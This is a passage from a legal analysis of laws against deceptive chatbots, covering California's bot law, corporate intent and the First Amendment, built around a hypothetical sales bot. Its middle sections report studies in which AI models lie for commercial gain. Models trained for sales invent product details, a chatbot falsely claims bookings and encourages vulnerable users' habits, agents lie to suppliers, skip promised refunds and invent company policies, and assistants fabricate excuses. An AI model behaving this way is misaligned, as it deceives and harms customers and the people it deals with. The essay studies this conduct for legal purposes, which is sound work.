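| Speeches with unsupported figures, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Speeches with unsupported figures, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Posts with unsupported figures, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Posts with unsupported figures, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

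In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Training also made Llama's pitches more persuasive. In 520 of 925 comparisons, human judges said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy.

El and Zou overstate their findings when they conclude that optimising for competitive success "consistently erodes alignment". Their 14 per cent rise in misleading pitches from Llama amounts to about three more pitches in every thousand. It may also be noise, since GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times and rated between 1.76 and 2.54 per cent of them misleading. Qwen's misleading pitches increased more, but after rejection fine-tuning its pitches won barely half of their contests against the untrained version's, so the false claims cannot have won many sales. The check on speeches and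 posts looked for numbers missing from the source, so it would flag true numbers from elsewhere and miss lies that contained no numbers.

El and Zou tried a second simulated audience, which they described only by traits such as age and income. Misleading sales pitches again became more common, rising from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent for Llama with text feedback. The rate of unsupported figures in speeches did not change on average. The experiment therefore supports the modest conclusion that training for sales can make false claims more common even when the instructions require accuracy.

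OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election task as unsafe when El and Zou tried to use it to train another model. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or for attention on social media, so OpenAI had in effect adopted its own purpose-limited rule.

An earlier experiment produced more extreme behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one task the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

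In another task, users discussed problems such as drug abuse with a chatbot therapist. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits, it learned to identify those users and encourage the habits, while giving other users appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues had written hints of gullibility into the vulnerable users' descriptions, which probably made them easier to identify than real people would be. Still, a regulator's investigator who posed as an ordinary customer might see only the good advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often missed the change, and using another model to filter the training data sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

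### Models that run a business

Current models sometimes deceive people to meet a commercial target without being specially trained to do so. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The instruction is "Do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance after one year of operation", according to Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6 this AI just passed the vending machine test*. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer who had bought an out-of-date Snickers, then reasoned that it could skip the refund because "every dollar matters".

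Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. By that standard, all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to offer. The new supplier matched the false price.

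GPT-6 Astra, the most profitable model, earned an average of $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. Opus 5.5 lied and earned $9,235. The results may also overstate how badly models would treat real people. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* points out that a model can rationalise bad behaviour if it does not think its actions affect anyone real.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gives better evidence about deceiving customers, because it checks that each model can answer correctly before testing whether it deceives. It tests 18 models in eight kinds of customer service, including refunds, rental deposits, insurance claims and debt collection. Each model first answers a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund on their card. If it answers correctly, it acts as the company's agent in a conversation with a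 simulated customer. In one condition, the model receives a private business objective that favours denying the claim, but no instruction to lie. In the other, it is ordered to deny the claim and invent an explanation.

With only the business objective, the models lied in about 24 to 25 per cent of conversations on average. With the order to lie, the figure was about 69 per cent. The averages conceal large differences:

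| Model, with a customer who starts with little trust | Business objective only | Ordered to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 86% |

The typical lie was an invented company policy. The customer's level of trust made little difference to how often the models lied, but it did affect whether the lies worked. Among the 11 models that lied most under the business objective, about 18 per cent of those lies succeeded with wary customers, compared with 58 per cent with trusting ones. Selection for a commercial goal evidently does not always produce more lies, since further training that favoured the company did not significantly increase the rate of lying, although those trials used only a few models and little data.

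Most of these lies would fall outside California's section 17941 even if the company had ordered them. When a bot invents a policy to avoid paying a refund, the purpose is not to "incentivize a purchase or sale", because the sale is over. Lies that stop a customer from cancelling a subscription are an exception. General consumer law, which requires no intent, fits these lies better.

### Whether a system can intend to deceive

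If no person intended a lie, a claimant might argue that the system did. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception for AI in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) turns it into a check that a computer can run. A system deceives a person about a claim if four things are true:

- The system intends to cause the person's decision.
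- The person believes the claim.
- The system does not believe the claim.
- The claim is false.

The definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour, so it does not require consciousness. Roughly, a system believes a claim if it acts as though the claim were true. It intends a result if the result is its reason for choosing one course of action over another. Suppose Dana calls the leaky boots waterproof, and the visitor buys them. If an honest pitch would have scored just as well had the visitor been certain to buy the boots anyway, then Dana made the false pitch to cause the purchase. Dana does not have to believe that the boots leak, and can have no opinion on the matter, like Thomas Carson's man at the bridge.

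The weak point is showing what the model believed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a language model's beliefs change easily with the context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If the shop's instructions describe Dana as a proud seller of excellent boots, the model may call them waterproof only because that suits the role. Asking a neutral question beforehand can show that the model is able to give the right answer, but not that it still held that belief during the sale.

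*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, harm and covertness, and accepts that it can arise without the designers intending it. Under this account, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Its influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how it is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Opus 5.5's dealings with suppliers fit this account well. In one run it calculated prices about a fifth below what it had really paid, then told a new supplier, who could not see the calculation, that these were its old supplier's prices.

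*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that it is hard to say what counts as reasoning or planning in an AI system. The watch case that became silicone could reflect a plan to win over customers or a habit of adding attractive details that training had strengthened. A model's written reasoning does not always show which explanation is right. Williams and colleagues found that training distorted their models' reasoning so that it justified whatever the training had rewarded, so the reasoning looks more like an excuse than a plan.

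Other definitions don't require intention. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs "in the pursuit of some outcome other than the truth". This definition covers a learned habit more easily, though a lawyer could still argue about what it means for software to pursue an outcome.

### Objective standards instead of intentions

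*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from the premise that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depends on intention, a company could escape liability by replacing an employee with a program. Ayres and Balkin propose two changes to prevent this. First, courts would presume that a program meant any result of its actions that was reasonably foreseeable. Second, where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, it would instead require the people who design, maintain and deploy the program to act reasonably.

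If a claimant sued Dana's shop under such a rule, the dispute would be about whether a reasonable shop would have expected false claims from a chatbot trained on sales, and what Dana's shop did to prevent them. The claimant would not need to find an email ordering a lie. The shop could, for example, have compared the chatbot's pitches with the product descriptions or counted returned boots against its score. Ayres and Balkin discuss defamation and copyright rather than sales, but they suggest similar duties for designers, including filters, testing and careful choice of training data. They add that a warning does not excuse careless design. A label would therefore protect the shop much less than it does in California.

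Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, challenge the premise that AI systems lack intentions. They cite experiments in which AI agents kept to their goals and formed their own strategies, and propose a list of factors for deciding when a given legal doctrine should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. This would not make the system a legal person. But Ayres and Balkin could concede that some systems have intentions and still defend objective standards, because a model's intentions are hard to prove and the company is the one that has to pay.

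A more serious objection is that Ayres and Balkin's presumption goes further than the tort rule they cite as a precedent. That rule treats people as intending a result if they know it is certain or substantially certain to follow. Their presumption also covers results that are merely foreseeable, which is closer to negligence. Under section 17941, it would treat a shop that trained Dana carelessly the same as one that ordered the lie. The California Legislature banned purposeful deception, and a court could not turn that ban into a duty of care by calling the change a presumption. Carelessness may well deserve a penalty, but a legislature would have to enact that standard, and it could set lower penalties for careless companies.

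### Whose purpose counts

The people and systems involved in a single lie may have different goals. A provider may have trained its model to please users, the deployer may have told it to sell boots, and the customer may have wanted to keep their feet dry. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the system might also intend the sale.

The customer-service experiment shows how hard it can be to attribute a lie to one company. Given the same business objective, GPT-5.5 told no lies and DeepSeek V4 Pro told many. The lies therefore result from the provider's training combined with the deployer's objective, and each company can truthfully say that it never asked for them. Under California's ban, only the intentions of the person who uses the bot matter. Texas's clause can apply to both companies, but it does not let the state combine one company's training with the other's instructions to establish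 a forbidden aim.

Sometimes the deception benefits the user. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes a test in which six personal assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim period had ended. Simulated recipients answered their messages. Fable 5.1 falsely blamed the late request on the user's mother's illness. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the user could not complete a bank's identity check, including that she was abroad. The user had not asked the assistants to lie, so section 17941 would not apply to her. Consumer law would also do little for a deceived train company, because the user is not a trader.

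Relying on the system's own purpose is also difficult because section 17941 applies to a "person", so a court would have to attribute the chatbot's intention to the company, much as civil law often holds employers liable for their employees' lies. Ayres and Balkin support attribution by arguing that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. It is less clear whether a court could use this argument to attribute to the deployer the state of mind that the statute requires. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this difficulty because either the system's own objective or an effect without any objective is enough.

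### Whether "maximise sales" is a purpose to deceive

If "purpose" means an aim, a Californian claimant can use an instruction to maximise sales to prove only the last of the three aims that section 17941 requires, that the shop wanted a sale. The instruction doesn't show that the shop wanted visitors to mistake Dana for a human or to believe something false about the boots. The shop could also cite GPT-6 Astra, which made the most money without lying, as evidence that a company can want profit without wanting deception.

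The exact wording of a company's instruction to its chatbot matters. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a real shop in the company's office and was instructed to "generate profits". "Do whatever it takes" is more suspicious, because it could mean that the company wants the chatbot to lie if lying is profitable, and under the Model Penal Code a conditional purpose generally counts as a purpose. But sales managers say such things to human staff without meaning that they should commit fraud, so the phrase alone is weak evidence that the company intended deception. The evidence is stronger if the company has seen the chatbot respond to the phrase by lying and still keeps it.

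A company that has seen test results may also have knowledge, the Code's second-highest grade. If the shop knows that 2.6 per cent of Dana's pitches are misleading and sends out 10,000 more, it can expect about 260 misleading pitches. It is practically certain to mislead somebody, though it cannot say whom. That might be enough to violate a ban on knowingly deceiving customers, but not California's ban, which also requires purpose.

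If "purpose" means a field of activity, the instruction helps the claimant by showing that the chatbot was working in sales. New Jersey's labelling rule would then apply, but a clear label would satisfy it even if training had taught Dana to lie about the boots.

If "purpose" means declared use, a ban would probably not cover Dana, because the shop's documents would probably describe Dana as a sales assistant and no company is likely to advertise a chatbot that lies. A rule modelled on the EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes would instead depend on what the provider could foresee. After the customer-service experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro's provider would struggle to argue that false claims to customers were unforeseeable, while GPT-5.5's provider could cite the same experiment in its defence.

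## Proving a deployer's purpose

Few companies write down that they want to deceive their customers, so a claimant under California's section 17941 usually has to infer a company's purpose from what its staff wrote, knew and did. Courts accept this kind of proof. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), reproduced on OpenJurist, a federal appeals court observed that direct evidence can rarely prove wilfulness, because it is a state of mind, and that the usual method is to draw reasonable inferences from the facts.

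NGL Labs, which sent teenagers computer-generated messages that appeared to come from their friends, put more in writing than most companies do. The FTC's *NGL Complaint* (2024) quotes text messages between the company's two founders and their staff. NGL settled, so no court tested the allegations, but the texts are good examples of the evidence a claimant would look for.

### What staff wrote and what they kept doing

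Direct statements are the best evidence. In July 2022 one founder, Raj Vir, wrote that a notification announcing new messages was "kinda a lie". The other, Joao Figueiredo, answered that it got far more engagement, and Vir suggested that they might need to keep sending what the company called "fake questions" forever. When an employee asked why the fake questions were still going out, Vir told the team to continue. Figueiredo wanted to make it "way harder to find out we sent them". He came close to admitting that he intended to mislead people about who was writing.

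Circumstantial evidence can help prove purpose when direct evidence is incomplete. The app showed a button under messages the company had generated itself, offering to reveal "who sent this", and the button led to a paid subscription. A jury could infer from that design alone that NGL wanted to sell subscriptions by making users curious about senders it had invented. Figueiredo had also noticed that users in countries where English was not the main language were more likely to leave, because messages in English were obviously fake, so he knew that the messages worked only on people who believed them.

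Growth is weaker evidence of purpose. Fewer than 1,000 people downloaded the app in its first six months, but millions did in June and July 2022, after the fake messages began. This suggests a motive to continue them, but an app can become popular for other reasons.

A company that continues a practice after complaints has trouble denying that it knew people were being deceived. NGL's users left dozens of negative reviews about the fake messages, journalists tested the app and reported on them, and the company's product lead warned that Apple might accuse NGL of tricking people into buying subscriptions. In August 2022 NGL added a line saying that the messages came "from team NGL". Figueiredo, a founder, wrote that people who read it did not think "it's a bot". A label normally suggests that a company wanted to inform people, but this one helps the claimant because NGL kept it even though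 a founder knew it was failing.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) makes similar allegations against the maker of Sendit, another anonymous messaging app. The department alleges that the chief executive knew of complaints about fake messages, and that after the company learned of an FTC investigation, it made only minor changes to the wording of the buttons that sold subscriptions.

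Complaints are better evidence that a company knew about a deception than that it wanted it, because the company may have disbelieved them or been slow to act. The case that it wanted the deception is stronger if it could easily have stopped it and had a financial reason not to. Public complaints are also evidence of knowledge. The Consumer Federation of America's *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies* describes therapy characters that claimed to be licensed. If such characters were still making that claim a year later, it would be hard for Character.AI or Meta to argue that nobody had told them.

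### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Suppose the buyer at Dana's shop knows that the boots leak, an engineer knows that Dana claims to be human, and the marketing manager knows that Dana's sales are rising. The three have never told each other what they know. American courts disagree about whether the shop knows that it is deceiving its customers.

The Bank of New England case supports combining employees' knowledge. On 31 occasions a customer used several cheques at once to withdraw more than $10,000 in cash, and the bank failed to file the reports that federal law required. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew one part of the reporting rule, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that this would convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide information among their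 staff and should not escape liability when no single employee holds all of it.

The D.C. Circuit (2010), another federal appeals court, rejected this approach in a case against SAIC, a contractor that advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive material. The government alleged that SAIC had falsely certified that it had no conflicts of interest. The trial judge had told jurors to combine employees' knowledge into "one collective pool of information". The False Claims Act penalises knowingly false claims for government money, and its definition of "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. The appeals court held that the judge's instruction was too loose even for this act. According to *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the court objected to proof "by piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge".

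The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, took a middle position, as the law firm Venable explains. It held a contractor liable for a false certificate because at least one employee knew the facts that made it false, even though the employee who submitted it did not. The penalty was $195,000.

| Approach | Does the shop know that the boots leak? | Does it know the whole deception? |
|---|---|---|
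| Add knowledge together (Bank of New England) | yes | yes |
| One informed employee is enough (Fourth Circuit) | yes, through the buyer | no, because nobody knows all of it |
| No adding together (D.C. Circuit) | yes, if the buyer's knowledge meets the statute's test | no |

These rulings interpret other statutes, and none of them binds California's courts on section 17941. Even the most generous would not be enough for a claimant under that section. In the Bank of New England case, the judge let the jury combine what different employees knew, but required a separate finding of wilfulness. The jury had to find either that an employee had acted wilfully or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". To decide the latter, it could consider how the bank trained its staff, checked their compliance and responded to warnings.

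Indifference does not easily satisfy the purpose requirement in section 17941. A violation requires that someone misled visitors about Dana's identity for the purpose of deceiving them about the boots. The buyer, the engineer and the marketing manager may all have been careless, but none of them planned that. In an earlier case, the D.C. Circuit ruled that separate acts of negligence by employees cannot add up to a wrongful corporate intent.

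Deliberate ignorance also doesn't prove purpose. The jury in the bank's case could infer knowledge if the bank had consciously avoided learning about the reporting rule. If Dana's shop stopped saving chats a week after the first complaint, a claimant could argue that the shop already suspected what the chats contained. This would help prove that the shop knew about the lies, but the claimant would still need evidence that it wanted them.

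### What an AI company's records can show

A chatbot's instructions are usually written down, while a human salesperson's may only have been spoken, and this gives a claimant an advantage. The most important record is often the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Records of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different users and compares the results, are also useful.

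| Record | What it can help to prove | The company's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | what the company told the bot to say about itself or a product | the bot ignored the instruction, or a junior employee wrote it |
| Persona instructions | that the company wanted a human name, face or life story | users understood the character as fiction |
| Training objective | what the company rewarded, such as sales or time spent | wanting sales is not wanting lies |
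| A/B test | that the company knew a deception paid and chose it | the winning version sold more for another reason |
| Internal policy | what managers allowed or forbade | allowing something is not aiming at it |
| Complaint log | the date from which the company knew | staff did not believe the complaints |
| Vendor contract | who chose the persona and who had to test it | the terms were standard and nobody negotiated them |

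Suppose the shop tests two versions of Dana, one labelled as a bot and one unlabelled, with a woman's name and photograph. The unlabelled version sells 12 per cent more boots, so the shop drops the label. The record of that test would be very strong evidence that the shop wanted visitors to mistake Dana for a human in order to make money. But if both versions described the boots accurately, the test would not show any aim to deceive people about the boots. A second test, comparing "waterproof" with "keeps out light rain", might show that aim if the shop also knew that the boots leaked.

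Earlier versions of a system prompt can matter more than the current one. An instruction to answer honestly when asked helps the company, but its deletion helps the claimant if the file's history shows that a manager removed it the day after seeing the sales figures.

Meta's internal chatbot standards, which Horwitz described in his 2025 report on Thongbue Wongbandue's death, show both the value and the limits of a policy document as evidence. The standards allowed chatbots to give false medical information because no policy required accuracy. They also did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people. A claimant could use the first point to show that Meta considered false answers and chose to tolerate them, which is evidence of knowledge or recklessness. The missing restriction is weaker evidence, because Meta may have left it out deliberately or never thought of it. An email explaining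 the omission would be stronger evidence than the standards. Neither point shows that Meta wanted users to believe a falsehood, let alone that it wanted this in order to sell something.

### Four shops and one bot

Suppose four shops called Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm sell the same leaky boots. Each runs Dana on its website without labelling it as AI. At each shop, Dana tells a visitor in California that it is human and that the boots are waterproof, and the visitor buys a pair.

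Several elements of section 17941 are the same for all four shops. Each shop is a "person", since the definition includes companies. Each uses a bot, if a court accepts that a chat window is an "account". The conversations take place online with someone in California. No shop has disclosed that Dana is a bot, so none can use the disclosure defence. Each shop wants to sell boots, so the disputes are about the other two aims.

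| Shop | What the records show | Intent to mislead about identity | Purpose of deceiving about the boots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | the system prompt tells Dana to deny being an AI | proved | fails |
| Birch | no instruction about identity | fails | fails |
| Cedar | a vendor's default persona, which Cedar never changed | fails | fails |
| Elm | training for sales, and a manager who kept Dana after learning that it lied | doubtful, and the likeliest to fail | a reasonable inference |

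**Ash** wrote, "If anyone asks, say you are a human member of staff." This is very strong proof of identity deception. But Ash's staff believed the supplier's claim that the boots were waterproof, so the content element fails. The claimant could still argue, more weakly, that Dana's denial is itself false content. A stronger case would need evidence that Ash knew about the leaks, such as a record of customers returning wet boots.

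Birch never told Dana what to say about itself. Dana says it is human only because the underlying model tends to do so. The legal claim fails on this point because Birch did not intend to mislead anyone about Dana's identity, and nothing suggests that it wanted to lie about the boots either. The case would change if a manager had removed a label identifying Dana as an AI from a draft of the website because it put customers off.

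When Cedar bought Dana, the chatbot already had a human name, a photograph and an instruction to deny being artificial. The vendor wanted visitors to think Dana was human, while Cedar only wanted a chatbot that could sell boots. The identity element fails against Cedar because a supplier's intention is not automatically attributed to its customer. The vendor may also escape liability, since it is doubtful that a supplier "uses" a bot to talk to another company's visitors. The contract and the sales brochure could be decisive. If the brochure promised that shoppers would take Dana for a member of staff, and Cedar's manager chose it for that reason, Cedar did intend to mislead them about Dana's identity. The claimant would still have to prove that Cedar wanted to deceive people about the boots.

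Elm trained Dana to maximise sales. Customers then complained that Dana had lied about being human and about the boots. The manager read the complaints, looked at the sales figures and changed nothing. From that day Elm knew about both lies and could have corrected them, but it chose the revenue instead. A jury could reasonably infer that Elm wanted customers to keep believing the boots were waterproof.

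The case against Elm is weakest on the identity element. The manager may have valued the false claim about the boots without caring whether anyone thought Dana was human. Section 17941 requires the lie about identity to serve the lie about the product, so telling both in one conversation is not enough. A note saying "they believe her because they think she's staff" would connect the two. Without such a note, Elm might escape liability under the bot law despite knowing about both lies, though it could still be liable under general consumer law.

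Elm could not avoid liability by blaming the software. Since January 2026, a California statute called AB 316 has barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence for harm it caused, according to the *California AI Law Table*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury. But the claimant must still prove Elm's purpose, which is an element of the violation. Elm's better argument is that the claimant has failed to do so, and it can make that argument without mentioning autonomy.

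### Who can obtain the records

A deceived customer usually has little evidence beyond the chat transcript. A lawsuit would let the customer demand the company's internal documents, but only if the claim is plausible enough to survive an early motion to dismiss. Federal courts help by letting claimants allege state of mind in general terms, but they require detail about the circumstances of a fraud. Outsiders can also test a bot repeatedly to find out what it says and how often, but these tests can't show why the company left it that way.

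Public prosecutors in California are better placed. Steptoe's *2023 Annual Overview of California's Unfair Competition Law* (2023) explains that they can serve investigative demands before filing a suit. They can also hire private lawyers who are paid only if they win, and even small public bodies can seek penalties for conduct across the state. A city attorney with a modest budget could therefore demand Elm's complaint log and Ash's system prompt.

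Under the Texas AI statute, the attorney general needs a complaint through the official website before demanding information from "the person reported". If a complaint names only a shop that uses a chatbot, the vendor that designed the chatbot may be able to refuse such a demand until somebody reports the vendor too.

Much of what the Texas Legislature lets the attorney general request is general. It includes high-level descriptions of the system's purpose and intended use, the data it processes, its outputs and the company's safeguards. A company that writes such a description after a complaint is unlikely to include a plan to incite violence. Two items on the list are more useful:

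- **Performance metrics.** "Any metrics" used to evaluate the system could reveal that the company rewarded a chatbot for long conversations whatever they were about.
- **Known limitations.** These could show that testers had already seen the chatbot encourage self-harm.

The attorney general may also request "any other relevant documentation reasonably necessary" for the investigation. A company could argue that this phrase covers only documents like the summaries listed before it. The attorney general could reply with good reason that section 552.052 depends on what someone intentionally aimed to do, which a high-level description can rarely show. On this reading, system prompts, test results and staff messages are reasonably necessary. If a court sided with the company, the state would have to investigate intent using documents like those summaries.

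Under Texas's ban on discriminatory AI, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent. The legislature put no such limit in section 552.052, so a court could treat a pattern of harmful conversations as evidence of the company's aim, especially if the company knew about the pattern. The pattern would still be only evidence, because section 552.052 does not ban AI for its effects alone.

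### California's enforcement record

There appear to be no reported court decisions or officially announced enforcement actions under section 17941 since the law took effect in July 2019. But a claimant may have cited the section in a complaint that settled before any ruling, or a prosecutor may have privately persuaded a company to add a label.

The lack of reported cases may have causes other than an unworkable purpose requirement. One possibility is that companies comply. A label costs almost nothing and gives a complete defence, so a business with lawyers has little reason to omit one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in 2025 that an initial disclosure is relatively simple to program, as a first message or a banner, and described transparency as the industry standard for customer-service bots and large language models. If companies are complying, the law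 may work mainly by deterring violations, although companies may also label their bots because customers expect it or because other states require it.

Deterrence has limits, because people who run fake accounts in bulk are hard to identify and unlikely to worry about a state law that names no penalty. The committee noted that in the last quarter of 2024 Meta acted against 1.4 billion accounts it had judged to be bots, though many of them may have had nothing to do with California, sales or elections.

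The missing enforcement clause is another explanation, since nobody has a specific duty or budget to enforce the law. Private claimants, like prosecutors, might sue under the Unfair Competition Law instead. In *No Bots About It*, Anscombe, Sheridan and Brooks expected class-action lawyers to try this. Orrick's *Preparing for Private Right of Action Under Calif. Privacy Law* (2020) quotes a federal appeals ruling, *Chabner v. United of Omaha*, under which the Unfair Competition Law (section 17200) can support a private suit "even if the predicate statute does not". That gives customers a better option than suing under the bot law itself, which Richard Schwartz thought courts would probably reject. But a private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, so deceived voters and the lonely man could not use it.

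In 2025 the sponsor of AB 410, the National Youth AI Council, called the bot law's intent-based standard "outdated", saying it missed wider dangers. The council did not complain that prosecutors had tried to prove intent and failed. Separately, the bill would have let local prosecutors as well as the attorney general sue.

The NGL case suggests that prosecutors with a strong case may leave out the bot law mainly because it would add work without adding much to the penalty. Lack of evidence about purpose is a poor explanation in this case, since the Los Angeles District Attorney had texts in which the founders discussed the deception and its commercial value. The claim under section 17200 already listed four other laws that NGL had allegedly broken: the state's false advertising law, the FTC Act, a federal law on online subscriptions and a federal rule on children's privacy.

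State officials have promoted this reliance on general law. Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has given examples of AI uses that could violate existing law and has stressed that the Unfair Competition Law is worded broadly enough to cover new forms of deception. For sales, the lack of cases under the bot law may therefore be a sign that the law is redundant more than that it is unworkable. Elections are different because these general laws mostly cover business. The difficulty of proving purpose, the missing enforcement clause and the anonymity of many operators may all contribute to the lack of election cases, but it is unclear how much each one matters.

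For some large companies, purpose will soon matter less. *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. From 1 January 2027, the law will forbid businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer-service chatbot as human. Faisal mentions no requirement to prove intent. If Ash had that much revenue, its system prompt would be enough to show a violation, whatever its staff believed about the boots.

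## Free speech as the reason for narrow drafting

California's legislators required prosecutors to prove a deployer's purpose largely because of the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. Supporters of a narrow ban argue that a bot's output carries human speech, that a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false, and that forcing a speaker to add a label also burdens speech. They conclude that a legislature should act against deceptive bots only where the bots threaten a harm that courts already recognise, such as fraud. Each of these claims is more persuasive for an artist's or activist's bot account than for a company's chatbot.

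### The human speech behind a bot

Lamo and Calo (2019) gave the fullest scholarly version of the argument in *Regulating Bot Speech*. They found a rough consensus among legal scholars that the First Amendment covers bots. The Supreme Court has extended the amendment's protection to new media such as video games, and speech does not have to be original to qualify. A programmer who cannot predict what a bot will post next is still using it to communicate. Listeners also have rights, and in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* American academics could assert theirs to hear a foreign communist whom the government had kept out of the country.

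Even if the First Amendment covers a bot's output, a law restricting that output may still pass the usual tests. The claim that humans are speaking through the bot was also easier to accept in 2018, when many bots posted text that somebody had written. When a companion chatbot tells a user that it is human, nobody at the company has written that sentence. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the output. That right is a weak basis for objecting to labels, because a user who learns that a character is artificial can keep talking to it.

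### Lies that the Constitution protects

The leading case on false speech is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made this lie a crime whatever the liar hoped to gain. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices found the act unconstitutional. Four reasoned that falsity alone does not remove constitutional protection, and contrasted the act with laws against fraud, perjury and defamation, which require more than a lie. The other two applied a less demanding test but thought that Congress could have drafted the act more narrowly.

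In 2013, Congress passed a new act that punishes people who lie about medals only if they aim to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. This replaced a conduct ban with a purpose-limited one.

A companion chatbot that claims to be human resembles Alvarez, since it lies about itself without asking for anything. But Alvarez was boasting to a meeting, while the chatbot is answering one person's sincere question as part of a company's for-profit service. The justices also accepted laws against impersonating government officials, which can apply even if nobody loses money. So harms other than lost sales and misled voters can justify punishing a lie.

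*Alvarez* is an even weaker objection to disclosure requirements. The four justices preferred to answer lies with true information, and suggested that the government could expose false claims by publishing a database of medal winners. A label works in much the same way, by telling people that they are dealing with a bot.

### Labels as compelled speech

The objection to labels is that the government usually may not force people to say things. The rule is looser for businesses. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to make disclosures "reasonably related" to preventing consumer deception. Food companies must print nutrition information on their packets for similar reasons.

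Even in commerce, there are limits on what governments can make businesses say. Lamo and Calo describe how two federal appeals courts disagreed over graphic warnings on cigarette packets, which one court saw as forcing tobacco companies to campaign against their own product. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that California could not make pregnancy centres tell patients about abortion services. But "this is a chatbot" is short, factual and hard to dispute, which makes it more like a manufacturer's name on a packet than like either of those messages.

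Outside commerce, labeling a bot can defeat the speaker's purpose. Lamo and Calo's examples include @MagicRealismBot, an account that posted ideas for strange stories and left readers unsure whether a machine was writing them. They also describe an experiment in which the political scientist Kevin Munger used Twitter bots that posed as black or white men to rebuke users who had sent racist abuse. The rebukes reduced the abuse most when they seemed to come from white men with many followers. Munger could not have run that test if each account had announced that it was a bot.

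Munger meant to deceive people about identity, as did the University of Zurich researchers who invented a rape survivor to win arguments on Reddit. A law that bans deception only when it is meant to influence sales or votes covers neither experiment. A legislature that wanted to permit one and forbid the other would have to distinguish them by something else, such as the participants' consent, the risk of distress or an ethics committee's approval.

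### Proving that an account is human

Enforcing bot disclosure laws could also threaten anonymous speech, which the First Amendment protects. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Lamo and Calo imagine an anonymous Twitter account that keeps posting eccentric criticism of a local politician, who tells a prosecutor that it must be an unlabelled bot. If a person is writing the posts, the easiest way to prove it is to come forward. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is that tweet from a human?*, Calo said disclosure laws could become a tool for unmasking people "just by calling them bots".

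When Lamo and Calo wrote, most people could still expose a bot by talking to it for a while. They predicted that the problem would grow as bots improved, and it has. A platform or another trusted body could certify that an account belongs to a human without revealing who that person is, but a prosecutor would not have to accept the certificate.

The danger to anonymous speakers hardly arises with a company's own chatbot. The shop openly runs Dana, its sales bot, so the state can require a label on it without making any human customer prove anything. A law could avoid most of the danger by covering chatbots that businesses offer to the public but not social media accounts, though it would then miss the bots posing as citizens that worried California's legislators in 2018.

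### Fitting the rule to the harm

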